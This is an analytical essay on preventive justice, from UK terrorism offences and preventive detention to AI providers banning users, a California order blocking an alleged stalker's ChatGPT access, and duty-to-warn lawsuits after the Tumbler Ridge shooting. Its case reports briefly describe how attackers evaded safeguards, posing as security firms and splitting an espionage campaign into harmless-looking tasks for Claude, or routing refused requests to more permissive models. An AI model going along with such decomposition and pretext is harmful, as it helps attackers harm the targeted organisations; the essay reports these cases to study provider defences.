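A legislature can let the state intervene before an attempt by making preparation a crime. Under section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, anyone who intends to commit or assist an act of terrorism is guilty if he engages in "any conduct" in preparation for it. The maximum sentence is life. The prosecution must prove the intention beyond reasonable doubt, but the conduct can be slight, and the defendant need not have chosen a target. The Court of Appeal cleared Geddes of attempt although he had hidden in a school with a knife and tape. If his purpose had been terrorist, his conduct would have been well past the section 5 threshold.

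Typing a message to a chatbot can count as conduct under section 5. A man who asks for a building's layout as a step towards a terrorist attack has probably done enough, and the same conversation may prove his intention. Judge Posner, by contrast, took the view that talk in a chat room is not a substantial step. The main limit is the definition of terrorism, which requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause and so excludes a man who plans to attack a warehouse over a private grudge.

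Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 applies earlier still, because the prosecution need not prove any plan. It covers anyone who, without a reasonable excuse, collects or possesses information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist or, since 2019, views it online. In *R v G* (2009) the House of Lords confined the offence to material that by its nature calls for an explanation, such as a bomb-making manual but not a street map. The court also held that a mentally ill prisoner who said he had gathered such material to provoke his guards had no reasonable excuse. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a bomb recipe and saves it out of bravado would have much the same difficulty showing a reasonable excuse.

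The criminal lawyer Peter Ramsay calls crimes of this sort "purely preventive" offences. Hulme (2018), in *Preventive Justice*, reports that the category also includes failure to report a crime and breach of a preventive order. Ashworth and Zedner do not reject all such offences, but they think the case for requiring proof of a harmful intention grows stronger the further the conduct is from the harm. Section 5 meets that requirement, but section 58 does not.

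### Orders and detention

A court can impose a preventive order on someone who has not committed a crime. Under the anti-social behaviour order, which Parliament introduced in 1998 and has since replaced, a court could forbid someone to do otherwise lawful things, such as entering a particular street. Anyone who disobeyed faced up to five years in prison. Ashworth and Zedner object to this two-step design because the order is made under civil procedure, with looser rules of evidence, and breaching it can lead to prison for an act that may be harmless in itself.

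The strictest British version is the terrorism prevention and investigation measure, or TPIM, which replaced control orders in 2011. The Home Secretary can require a suspect to sleep at a given address, wear an electronic tag and limit his use of phones and computers. She must reasonably believe that he has been involved in terrorism-related activity and that the measures are necessary to protect the public, and a judge reviews her decision. The measures last a year, and she can extend them to a total of five years.

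Preventive detention takes away liberty altogether. American federal courts can hold a defendant before trial because he is dangerous, even if he is unlikely to flee. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), saying that the government's interest in community safety can, in appropriate circumstances, "outweigh an individual's liberty interest" (quoted in McLoughlin, Noone and Noone, *Security Detention, Terrorism and the Prevention Imperative*). The Court relied on safeguards Congress wrote into the law. The defendant must face a serious charge and have a hearing with a lawyer, and the prosecution must show by clear and convincing evidence that no condition of release would keep others safe.

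| Measure | Earliest point of use | What the state must show | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt (England and Wales) | An act more than merely preparatory | Intention to commit the full crime | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Section 5 | Any preparatory conduct | Intention to commit or assist terrorism | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Section 58 | Collecting, keeping or viewing | Knowledge of what the material is; no reasonable excuse, if the defendant raises one | Beyond reasonable doubt |
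| TPIM | Before any charge | Involvement in terrorism-related activity, and necessity | Reasonable belief |
| Pre-trial detention (US federal) | After a serious charge | No condition of release would keep others safe | Clear and convincing evidence |

The two offences keep the criminal standard of proof and reduce what the prosecution has to prove. The TPIM lowers the standard itself.

### Is prevention so different from punishment?

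Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, sees no obvious defect in detaining people before they commit a crime, if we could be as sure of the future crime as a jury must be of a past one. *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law* (Walen, 2013), a review of a volume of essays edited by Ashworth, Zedner and Patrick Tomlin, summarizes his argument. Schauer reasons that courts already imprison convicted people largely to stop them from offending again, and that detaining someone before a crime differs only in procedure and the standard of proof, which are matters of degree.

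Schauer is right about how ordinary prevention is, but his argument requires a degree of certainty that nobody has about another person's future choice. Walen adds that Schauer treats such a choice as just another uncertain fact, when we usually punish people because they have already made the choice. In *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, Zedner likewise objects that punishing people in advance denies them the chance to remain innocent.

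The philosopher R. A. Duff builds this into a wider presumption of innocence, which applies beyond criminal trials as a form of trust that citizens owe each other. In his view, people in a liberal democracy must accept some risk that others will wrong them. He would allow courts to require a defendant to turn up for trial, but not to jail him because of what he might do in the meantime.

Victor Tadros, who once agreed with Duff, replies with an example. On a freezing night, a man with a reputation for racism and violence asks for a bed in a hostel whose residents are mostly black. Jane, who runs it, has good reason to think that he might attack someone and that nobody could stop him. If she turns him away, he could fall seriously ill. Most people think she is permitted to turn him away, even though she would be acting on a prediction about a responsible adult. Tadros adds that the man could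 have avoided being a threat by showing better judgment and more self-restraint.

Walen is unconvinced because Jane has a special duty to her residents and none to the man, whereas the state owes the same concern to the person it detains as to those he may harm. The example also depends on the man's past, since the case for shutting him out would be much weaker if he had only ever expressed vile opinions. Walen would permit force based on a prediction only when the harm is imminent and no alternative exists.

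I think Duff's objection succeeds against locking up or tagging a person based only on a forecast. It is weaker against merely withdrawing help, as Jane does, and weaker still when the person has already made threats, which gives others a reason to stop trusting him.

Douglas Husak argues that detention hurts the detainee whatever the state calls it, which is a good objection to any government that runs a prison and calls it a regulatory facility. He proposes that the criminal law could be extended to people whose traits predict that they will be dangerous, provided they can control those traits. They would then get the protections of a criminal trial. The proposal has a serious drawback, because the state would be convicting people for their character.

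Carol Steiker, a Harvard criminal law scholar, examines whether proportionality can restrain preventive detention. In sentencing, the crime sets a rough ceiling, so twenty years for shoplifting is plainly too much. The severity of a preventive measure instead depends on how much harm officials fear. Proportionality therefore restrains officials least when they fear mass killing, which is also when the pressure to act is greatest. The other principles have to provide more of the restraint in those cases.

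### Prediction, democracy and regulation

Bernard Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007) argues against statistical profiling, partly because it can increase crime. Suppose two groups in a town commit 100 and 60 burglaries a year, and the police move patrols from the second group to the first because its rate is higher. If the first group has few other ways to earn money, it may cut its burglaries by only 5, while the second, now less policed, adds 10. The town then has 165 burglaries instead of 160. The extra patrols also record more of the first group's offences, so the next year's figures seem to confirm the profile. Harcourt also fears that having predictive tools changes people's idea of just punishment.

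His argument is a serious objection to group profiles, including any system that scores users by age, language or neighbourhood. It is weaker against evidence of what one person has said and done, and Ashworth and Zedner partly answer it by insisting on individual evidence.

Ramsay objects on political grounds. He argues that purely preventive offences penalise people for failing to reassure others that they are safe, and that a democracy depends on the state treating citizens as equals who are fit to govern themselves. The objection is strongest against section 58, which can criminalise a curious reader, and against orders that forbid lawful conduct. It is less persuasive against section 5, because a person preparing a massacre has done more than fail to reassure others.

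Christopher Slobogin, another American scholar, defends prevention if it is closely regulated. He argues that the state may detain a dangerous person only after the person's conduct has shown the risk, that it must prove a higher probability of harm to justify longer or harsher confinement, and that each case must be reviewed regularly. This provides some of what Steiker finds missing, since the state needs more proof to hold someone longer. It also requires risk estimates accurate enough to apply these different standards of proof.

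Carvalho criticises Ashworth and Zedner for a different reason. He argues that they extend the principles of punishment to prevention but pay too little attention to faults in the criminal law those principles come from. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't undermine the principles themselves. The right to a hearing, for example, is no less valuable because criminal courts sometimes fail to honour it.

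### The California order

In April 2026 a San Francisco court issued what amounts to a preventive order about a chatbot account. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe said that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk her. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for (1) A Temporary Restraining Order* (Doe, 2026) asked the court to make OpenAI block his access, ensure that he had no new accounts, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and other potential victims, and hand over his chat logs.

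Doe (2026) gave the evidence under oath in *Declaration of Jane Doe*. In 2025 the man became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea with ChatGPT's help. When she urged him to get treatment, he had the chatbot write psychological reports about her and sent them to her friends and colleagues. In a voicemail at the end of December he warned her that time was running out, and spoke of prison and of "walking away with your legs intact". A week later he texted, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him in January on felony charges that included bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to transfer him from jail. On 8 April the charges were dismissed and he won his release.

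On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's accounts suspended until a hearing on 6 May. He also told the company to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). News outlets do not seem to have covered the May hearing.

Good evidence of a risk to Doe herself supports the order. She had the man's voicemails and texts, and had already obtained an emergency protective order. The evidence from his OpenAI account is weaker. Her lawyers stressed that OpenAI had closed the account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. OpenAI upheld that decision on appeal, then reversed it the next day and told him the closure had been incorrect. The man, who wrote constantly about breathing, guessed that a word like "aerosolized" had triggered the closure.

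The lawyers also cited two conversation titles, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks the second probably refers to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnoea suffocate their unborn babies (*Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The exhibits support him, because a list of the man's files includes a paper on that theory. The weapons alarm may have been a mistake about someone who was dangerous for other reasons.

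Necessity is less clear, because OpenAI had already suspended the accounts. It says it did so on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, although Doe had sent it a notice of abuse naming the man the previous November. The order did stop OpenAI from changing its mind before the hearing, as it had done in August. But losing ChatGPT might not make Doe safer, because the man could still telephone her or go to her home. He also evidently knew of other AIs, since he sent her family a coded message and told them to paste it into "any AI".

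As a less restrictive means, the judge could have considered an order that blocked anything about Doe but left the rest of the service open. OpenAI argued that a ban for all purposes was too broad, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. That law covered a class of people and many websites, whereas this order concerned one man and one company's service. A narrower block would have depended on the filters that had already been wrong about him.

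The suspension was proportionate. It was to last about three weeks, OpenAI could restore the accounts in full once the order ended, and the harm Doe feared was her own death. The order to hand over the logs is more questionable. By his own account, the man had spent thousands of hours with ChatGPT, much of it on his health and his fears, and disclosing those conversations can't be undone. Doe had good reason to want any passages that threatened her, but a neutral reviewer could have picked those out, and the reports do not mention one.

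The order fails on procedural protection. The man was not a party to the case, and the court did not hear him. Under California's test for a temporary restraining order (TRO), a judge weighs the harm to the plaintiff against the harm to the defendant, which in this case was OpenAI. Doe's lawyers could therefore write that "the cost of complying with a TRO is zero". That was nearly true for OpenAI, but the test did not count the man's loss. OpenAI did mention his right to free speech, but he might one day sue the company, so it could not represent him as well as his own lawyer would. Volokh reports no discussion of the point by the judge. He accepts that such an emergency order may be justifiable, but he worries that a court imposed it in a separate proceeding without hearing the man it restricted.

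If Doe had sought a harassment order against the man himself, a judge could also have acted before hearing from him. But he would then have been entitled to the papers and a hearing within weeks, and he could have been punished for breaching the order. The order against OpenAI is milder because he commits no crime by opening another account. This makes it easy to overlook that he has lost something by court order.

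The order provides for review because it expires unless the court renews it on 6 May. The man could use that date only if somebody told him about it and, since he had been found incompetent, arranged for someone to speak for him.

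## The view that providers may end service on suspicion

OpenAI had already closed the man's accounts on its own when Judge Kahn ordered the company to keep them closed. A provider can end its service to a user without a criminal charge, a hearing or a judge. Defenders of this power argue that weaker evidence can justify a ban because a ban is much milder than an arrest.

### Why a ban needs less evidence than an arrest

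A banned user remains free, keeps her other software, and can usually open an account with a competitor the same day. The provider can also undo a mistake, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it restored the account it had closed over supposed weapons activity.

She also accepted the provider's terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit threats, weapons development and breaking into other people's systems, among other things. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. It can only stop serving a suspect, whereas the Home Secretary, acting on a similar belief, can use a TPIM to control where he sleeps.

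A provider is also responsible for its own part in a crime. If a company learns that a customer is using its model to write ransomware and keeps supplying it, the company is helping him. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell a crowbar to a man who talks about burgling his neighbour isn't punishing him. In Tadros's example, Jane turned a dangerous man away from her hostel. Her position is harder than the provider's or the shopkeeper's because her refusal might have damaged the man's health.

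A provider often does not need to predict what a user will do. A request for working ransomware breaks the rules when the user sends it, whatever he would have done with the result, so a reviewer can decide on past conduct. This works only if breaking the rule is a sign of danger. OpenAI's policies also forbid academic dishonesty and real-money gambling, and breaking those rules does not suggest that anyone is about to get hurt.

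By the earlier calculation, if a needless ban does the user one unit of harm and a timely one prevents fifty, the provider should act once the probability of a real threat passes 1/51, or about 2 per cent. That figure assumes that the ban works, and few people would want a company to close accounts when it is 97 per cent sure that the users are harmless. The calculation supports a lower threshold than for arrest, though probably not one as low as 2 per cent.

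Defenders add that a ban is not a punishment, because punishment condemns a person and is meant to make him suffer for a wrong, while a ban only ends the provider's help. This is convincing when a company closes one account, but less so when it tries to keep the person off its service altogether. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes banning a user's other accounts and taking steps to stop him opening new ones. It also describes enforcement as making clear to users that they have "crossed a line". That is lasting exclusion with a message of blame, and Husak's remark that detention hurts people whatever the state calls it applies here in a milder form.

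### How providers decide

OpenAI first flags content using classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match known files. Trained reviewers then read the flagged content together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software may detect alarming words but miss what the user meant. A reviewer can dismiss the alert, find a breach or ask for a closer look. If the breach warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and the user can appeal. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, which can end in a referral to the police.

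Anthropic's threat intelligence team traces connections between accounts and shares its findings with authorities, other companies and, in some cases, victims. Sharing can expose a user who has moved from one provider to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits Anthropic's published findings with helping OpenAI link an influence operation on Claude to an actor it had banned the year before.

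Anthropic also scores the people it investigates. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, explain that the score runs from 0 to 100 and adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero on any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to notice someone who has built working malware but has no known victim yet, or a beginner who has produced a dangerous tool by accident.

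An additive score makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but it is a poor basis for a ban on its own, because the beginner can score well above zero with no bad intention. Guru and colleagues say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a provider cannot treat a score of 60 as a 60 per cent chance of harm in the calculation above.

### What the bans interrupted

The largest published set of cases, scored by Guru and colleagues, comprises 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3 per cent) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it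 for lateral movement, which means moving through a network that the attacker has already breached.

These figures suggest that many bans came early, but they don't prove it. Someone can write malware with Claude and then use it on a victim without Anthropic seeing it. The users of more than half of the accounts also sought help collecting data from computers, some of which may have belonged to victims. Anthropic banned many more accounts than these and studied the ones it knew most about, so the percentages do not describe bans in general. Even on the strict view, some of these users had probably gone far enough to be arrested, since writing malware for a clear criminal purpose can be a substantial step under the Model Penal Code.

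Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Over ten days Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them and notified organisations that the group had attacked. The group had already broken into a handful of them. For the rest the bans may have been preemptive, though Anthropic doesn't claim to know how many break-ins it prevented.

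Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers the following months. One group of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to release it. They had taken more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted the data on a public website to pressure the victim to pay. Serious harm had already occurred, so the bans could only limit further harm.

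In a second case, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites for paying clients. It had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, some of them slanted rewrites of real journalists' work. The deception had begun, but hardly anyone was reading the articles. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build an audience. It also says that such operations often fail to find one, so the network might have gone unread even without a ban.

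The biological case comes closest to pure preemption. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a grant application that proposed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to its models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The company banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments.

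No harm had occurred, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended any. Anthropic had good evidence that the platform was evading its regional restrictions and much weaker evidence of danger. As with the pistols in *Rizzo*, the violation it could prove was not the danger that had alarmed it. The breach of the regional rule justifies the ban as a matter of contract, but it doesn't show that the suspicion about the virus was correct.

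OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows the same range. OpenAI reports banning a network, very probably in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency and was likely defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. The scammers had used ChatGPT to write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim. In another case, the model refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. His later status reports suggested that colleagues had launched the campaign without the model's help.

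In Google's best example of early action, it warned a software maker rather than banning a user. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to its maker. Google's analysts believe the criminals found the flaw with an AI model, though probably not Google's own Gemini. The analysts' warning to the maker may have stopped the attack before it began. It restricted nobody, and repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker, whichever model they use.

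In most of these cases the provider acted after some harm had begun, partly because the evidence that convinces a reviewer is often evidence of a crime in progress, such as a list of victims or a stolen database. The earlier a provider acts, the more it has to rely on predictions of what a user might do, as in the chikungunya case.

### Ban at once or keep watching

A provider that discovers an attack can close the account immediately or leave it open to learn more. An immediate ban stops the company from contributing to the harm, but it also warns the attacker, who may return under a new name. It may also leave accomplices in place and victims unaware of the theft.

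Watching a suspect also has a drawback, because the provider knowingly supplies the tool while it watches. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigator who watched him for a day to identify his partners would have acted too late. A dating scam that takes weeks to empty a victim's bank account leaves more time to investigate, although each day of watching may cost another victim money.

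The dilemma is less severe when a provider keeps records, because it can study past conversations after closing an account and loses only what the user would have revealed later. In the espionage case, Anthropic closed each account as it found it and continued to map the operation. A provider cannot study past conversations if it has agreed with a business customer not to store them. The chikungunya platform had such an arrangement, and Anthropic now argues that biological work on its strongest models should require some data retention.

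Later information can still matter a good deal. The platform's operator regained access within days of the ban, and only his later activity convinced Anthropic that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal. A provider can sometimes get such information more safely by leaving the account open while blocking the dangerous requests. Something like this happened by accident with a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its better models, so over several weeks he exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest, which by the company's estimate gave him mostly clerical help.

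Further monitoring gives reviewers a better chance to see that a user is innocent, for example that he is writing a thriller, but it also means they read more of his private conversations. He may prefer that to losing his account, but the provider doesn't ask him. The best rule probably depends on the harm. If the next step could be irreversible and the model is helping with it, the provider should cut off that help at once and investigate from its records. If the harm builds slowly and the evidence is ambiguous, a short period of restricted access is fairer to the user than ending service and gives the provider more information.

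### Restrictions on whole classes of user

Providers can also act before they suspect anyone, by limiting what unknown users may do. Anthropic blocks requests to its most capable models for work such as ransomware development as they arrive. Riskier security work that both attackers and defenders do must go through its Cyber Verification Program, where security professionals can verify their identity and continue. Anthropic also gives selected organisations early access to its strongest model for cyber defence under Project Glasswing. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions to some of its prohibitions, and it requires prior approval for any service that lets third parties use its models directly.

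Anthropic bases its argument for checking identity on an example from biology. Two researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and the classifier let most of the work through because its designers had aimed it at known weapons. A chemist looking for a painkiller may ask the same questions as one looking for a paralysing agent. Anthropic concludes that the provider has to look at who is asking, because it cannot tell the two apart from the text.

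Ashworth and Zedner would object if the state treated a whole class of people as dangerous without evidence about each of them. Verification reverses their presumption of harmlessness, because users must prove their legitimacy. Society accepts this for explosives and prescription drugs, where the check is quick, applies to everyone and implies no accusation. An AI provider can rely on that comparison if people who qualify can actually pass its check, but a self-taught security researcher with no employer may find this much harder than a bank's security team does.

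Identity is also an imperfect guide to purpose. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, in which thousands of scientists worked on biological weapons. Most believed their research was basic or defensive, so they could have passed a check by answering honestly. A regional block makes the opposite error by excluding ordinary civilian scientists along with the few whose work is worrying. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it regards as adversaries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

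### Objections

People increasingly need AI to do their jobs. A programmer or translator who loses access may lose clients, and a company whose product runs on a provider's model may have to shut the product down. Defenders of bans reply that these users can go to a competitor, but so can a dangerous user, which undermines the case for a ban. The chikungunya platform was built to pass the requests that Claude refused to a more permissive model. When switching is easy, a ban does little harm to innocent users but also does little to stop dangerous ones. Switching is harder when providers share their findings, which makes bans more effective but can seriously harm innocent users. Providers should therefore need better evidence before they name a user to each other than before they close an account.

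The size of the providers adds to the worry, since a few companies write the rules, investigate breaches and decide the outcome, and users can't negotiate the terms they accept. Anthropic's September cases include a group of Russian freelancers who were writing software for armed drones. Eight of the nine accounts it connected to them had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says that in its weapons cases it bans every account it can link to the actor. That is reasonable if one small team used all nine, since its members could move the drone work to another account. It would be unfair to a colleague who only shared an office or an internet connection with them.

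Another 2026 OpenAI case involved accounts connected to a scam operation in Cambodia. Some of the conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape, which fits reports that gangs traffic people and force them to run such frauds. If a ban only ends the provider's help and is not a punishment, closing those accounts was justified even if victims were using them, because the fraud was hurting others. But a person held in a compound may have had few other places to ask for advice, so a reviewer who sees signs of captivity has reason to do more than close the account.

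Providers also have commercial interests. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models to train competing ones, and Google (2026) says that it disabled accounts over attempts by private companies to copy its models' abilities. The companies say that a copied model lacks the original's safeguards. This is a valid safety concern, but a company protecting its market would make the same argument, and a reviewer should not treat copying like an attack on a person.

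Critics could be at risk in the same way. OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) that it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote posts blaming new AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI has a stake in that argument. It said it banned the accounts for covert manipulation, and it called the underlying debate legitimate. That distinction is sound, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI applied it correctly without seeing the accounts. When a banned user has been criticising the provider or competing with it, an independent reviewer should see the evidence before the ban becomes permanent.

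## The view that providers must warn the police

Banning a dangerous user ends the provider's help, but he can still carry out his plan, and nobody else learns of it. Some people therefore argue that providers must also warn the police.

Someone who plans an attack alone may hide it from his family and post nothing in public. If he describes it to a chatbot, the provider may be the only other party that knows. After OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, she was still free and could open another, and the police had heard nothing.

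The police can also find out more than a provider's reviewer, who sees only text. An officer can check whether there is a gun at the address and talk to the family. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had once seized firearms from the home, so a report about gun violence would have reached a force that already knew something about the household. On this view, the provider only has to report its concern and let the police, who are better placed to judge, decide whether the user is dangerous, and an unnecessary police visit does little harm compared with a killing.

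American and English law do not normally turn this moral argument into a legal duty. A bystander who sees that a stranger is in danger need not warn him. Courts make exceptions where the person who could give the warning has a special relationship with the victim or with the dangerous person. The best-known exception concerns therapists.

### From therapists to AI companies

Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told the people treating him that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They concluded that he needed to be confined and told the campus police, orally and in writing. The police found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued because nobody had warned the family.

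In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty arises from the therapist's relationship with the patient, and the court held that the campus police did not owe it because they had no such relationship. The therapists had told the police, as many people now want AI companies to do, but the victim's parents argued that this was not enough.

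The duty has limits. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in county custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county sent him home without a warning, and within a day he killed a small boy. The same court held that the county had owed no duty to warn, because he had threatened no identifiable child. Under California's present statute, a therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 American states impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 allow therapists to disclose threats without requiring it, and four recognise no such duty.

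In an article for general readers, Anat Lior (2026), a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a similar but narrow duty for AI companies. It would arise only after an automated system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case, and she suggests that it could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. Depending on the case, a company might meet the duty by restricting the account, telling the police or alerting an emergency contact the user has named. She thinks courts could apply this duty more easily than they could settle the disputed question of whether a chatbot is a defective product, because they would only have to decide whether the company knew enough to act and then acted reasonably.

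Her proposal would also cover danger to the user. She discusses a lawsuit against Google in which Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that its chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it.

Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists predict violence poorly, and that a provider's reviewers have less training and have never met the user. She also recognizes that Poddar had a particular victim in mind, whereas a chatbot user may talk about violence without mentioning anyone in particular. Her proposal leaves courts to decide how clearly a user must identify a target, which matters a great deal after *Thompson*.

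I find one of her arguments unconvincing. She says the duty would fit software companies better than therapists because the companies owe their users less confidentiality. But the law protects chatbot users weakly because legislators have done little for them, and weak protection is a poor reason to reduce it further. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that users still regard these conversations as sensitive.

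### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Courts may soon have to decide whether OpenAI owed such a duty. In April 2026 the families of seven people injured or killed in the attack sued the company in federal court in San Francisco. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they accuse it of negligence for not telling the police and of supplying a defective product. On 2 September another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, seeking compensation for public money spent after the attack and an order changing how OpenAI handles violent conversations.

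The two sides disagree about who decided not to make a report in June 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. In the September complaints, they allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint says that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman ratified it. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it directly. British Columbia alleges more simply that the company's leadership rejected its reviewers' advice. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy".

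Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said that the investigators and the legal department answer to him, and that political and public relations factors play no part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In the remarks Bond quotes, he does not address whether the investigators recommended a report. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher threshold for telling the police.

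If managers overruled trained investigators to protect the company's image, the fault lies in who had the power to decide. If the investigators applied OpenAI's standard and found that the case did not meet it, the dispute is over the standard itself. As 정 notes, a company's own threshold does not determine what care the law required of it, so OpenAI could have followed its rules and still been negligent.

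On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it has no duty like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The argument is both that a chatbot company is not a therapist and that the law protects only identifiable victims. Whether the second point applies here depends on exactly what Van Rootselaar wrote in June 2025, which the public does not know.

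The plaintiffs can use the product claim to get around the first point, because someone who helps create a danger can owe a duty to the people it threatens even without a special relationship. They say that OpenAI built its model GPT-4o to accept and reinforce violent thoughts. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. But a chatbot can refuse often and still help at other times. Mother Jones magazine, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on how to improve it.

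OpenAI wanted to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs sealed, but in the main ruling so far, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal. She allowed narrow redactions, such as operational guidance on making weapons, and ordered the plaintiffs to put their amended complaints on the public docket on 8 December. The parties still have to propose how to handle the complete logs. The judge said a central issue in the cases was how the chatbot responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

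Corley has not yet decided where the trials should take place. In its September motions, OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the cases involve the province's police, schools and gun laws (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report.

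### What OpenAI reports now

In June 2025 OpenAI's policy was to tell the police only if a user's planning was credible and imminent. The company said it did not report Van Rootselaar because "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for instance if officers turned up unannounced at their door. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group that doubts the value of mandatory reporting, considers that concern real.

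In April 2026 OpenAI stated that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. It called its criteria flexible, because a user may pose such a risk without stating the target, means or timing of an attack. The wording of the test hardly changed, but more kinds of evidence can now satisfy it. A reviewer who previously looked for a plan can now infer danger from other signs, such as a user's growing fixation on a grievance together with news that he has bought a gun. It is less clear how a reviewer can call a risk imminent when the user has given no hint of timing, so in such cases the requirement of imminence probably restrains reviewers less than it appears to.

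OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say which countries' police received the reports, how many led to arrests, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories.

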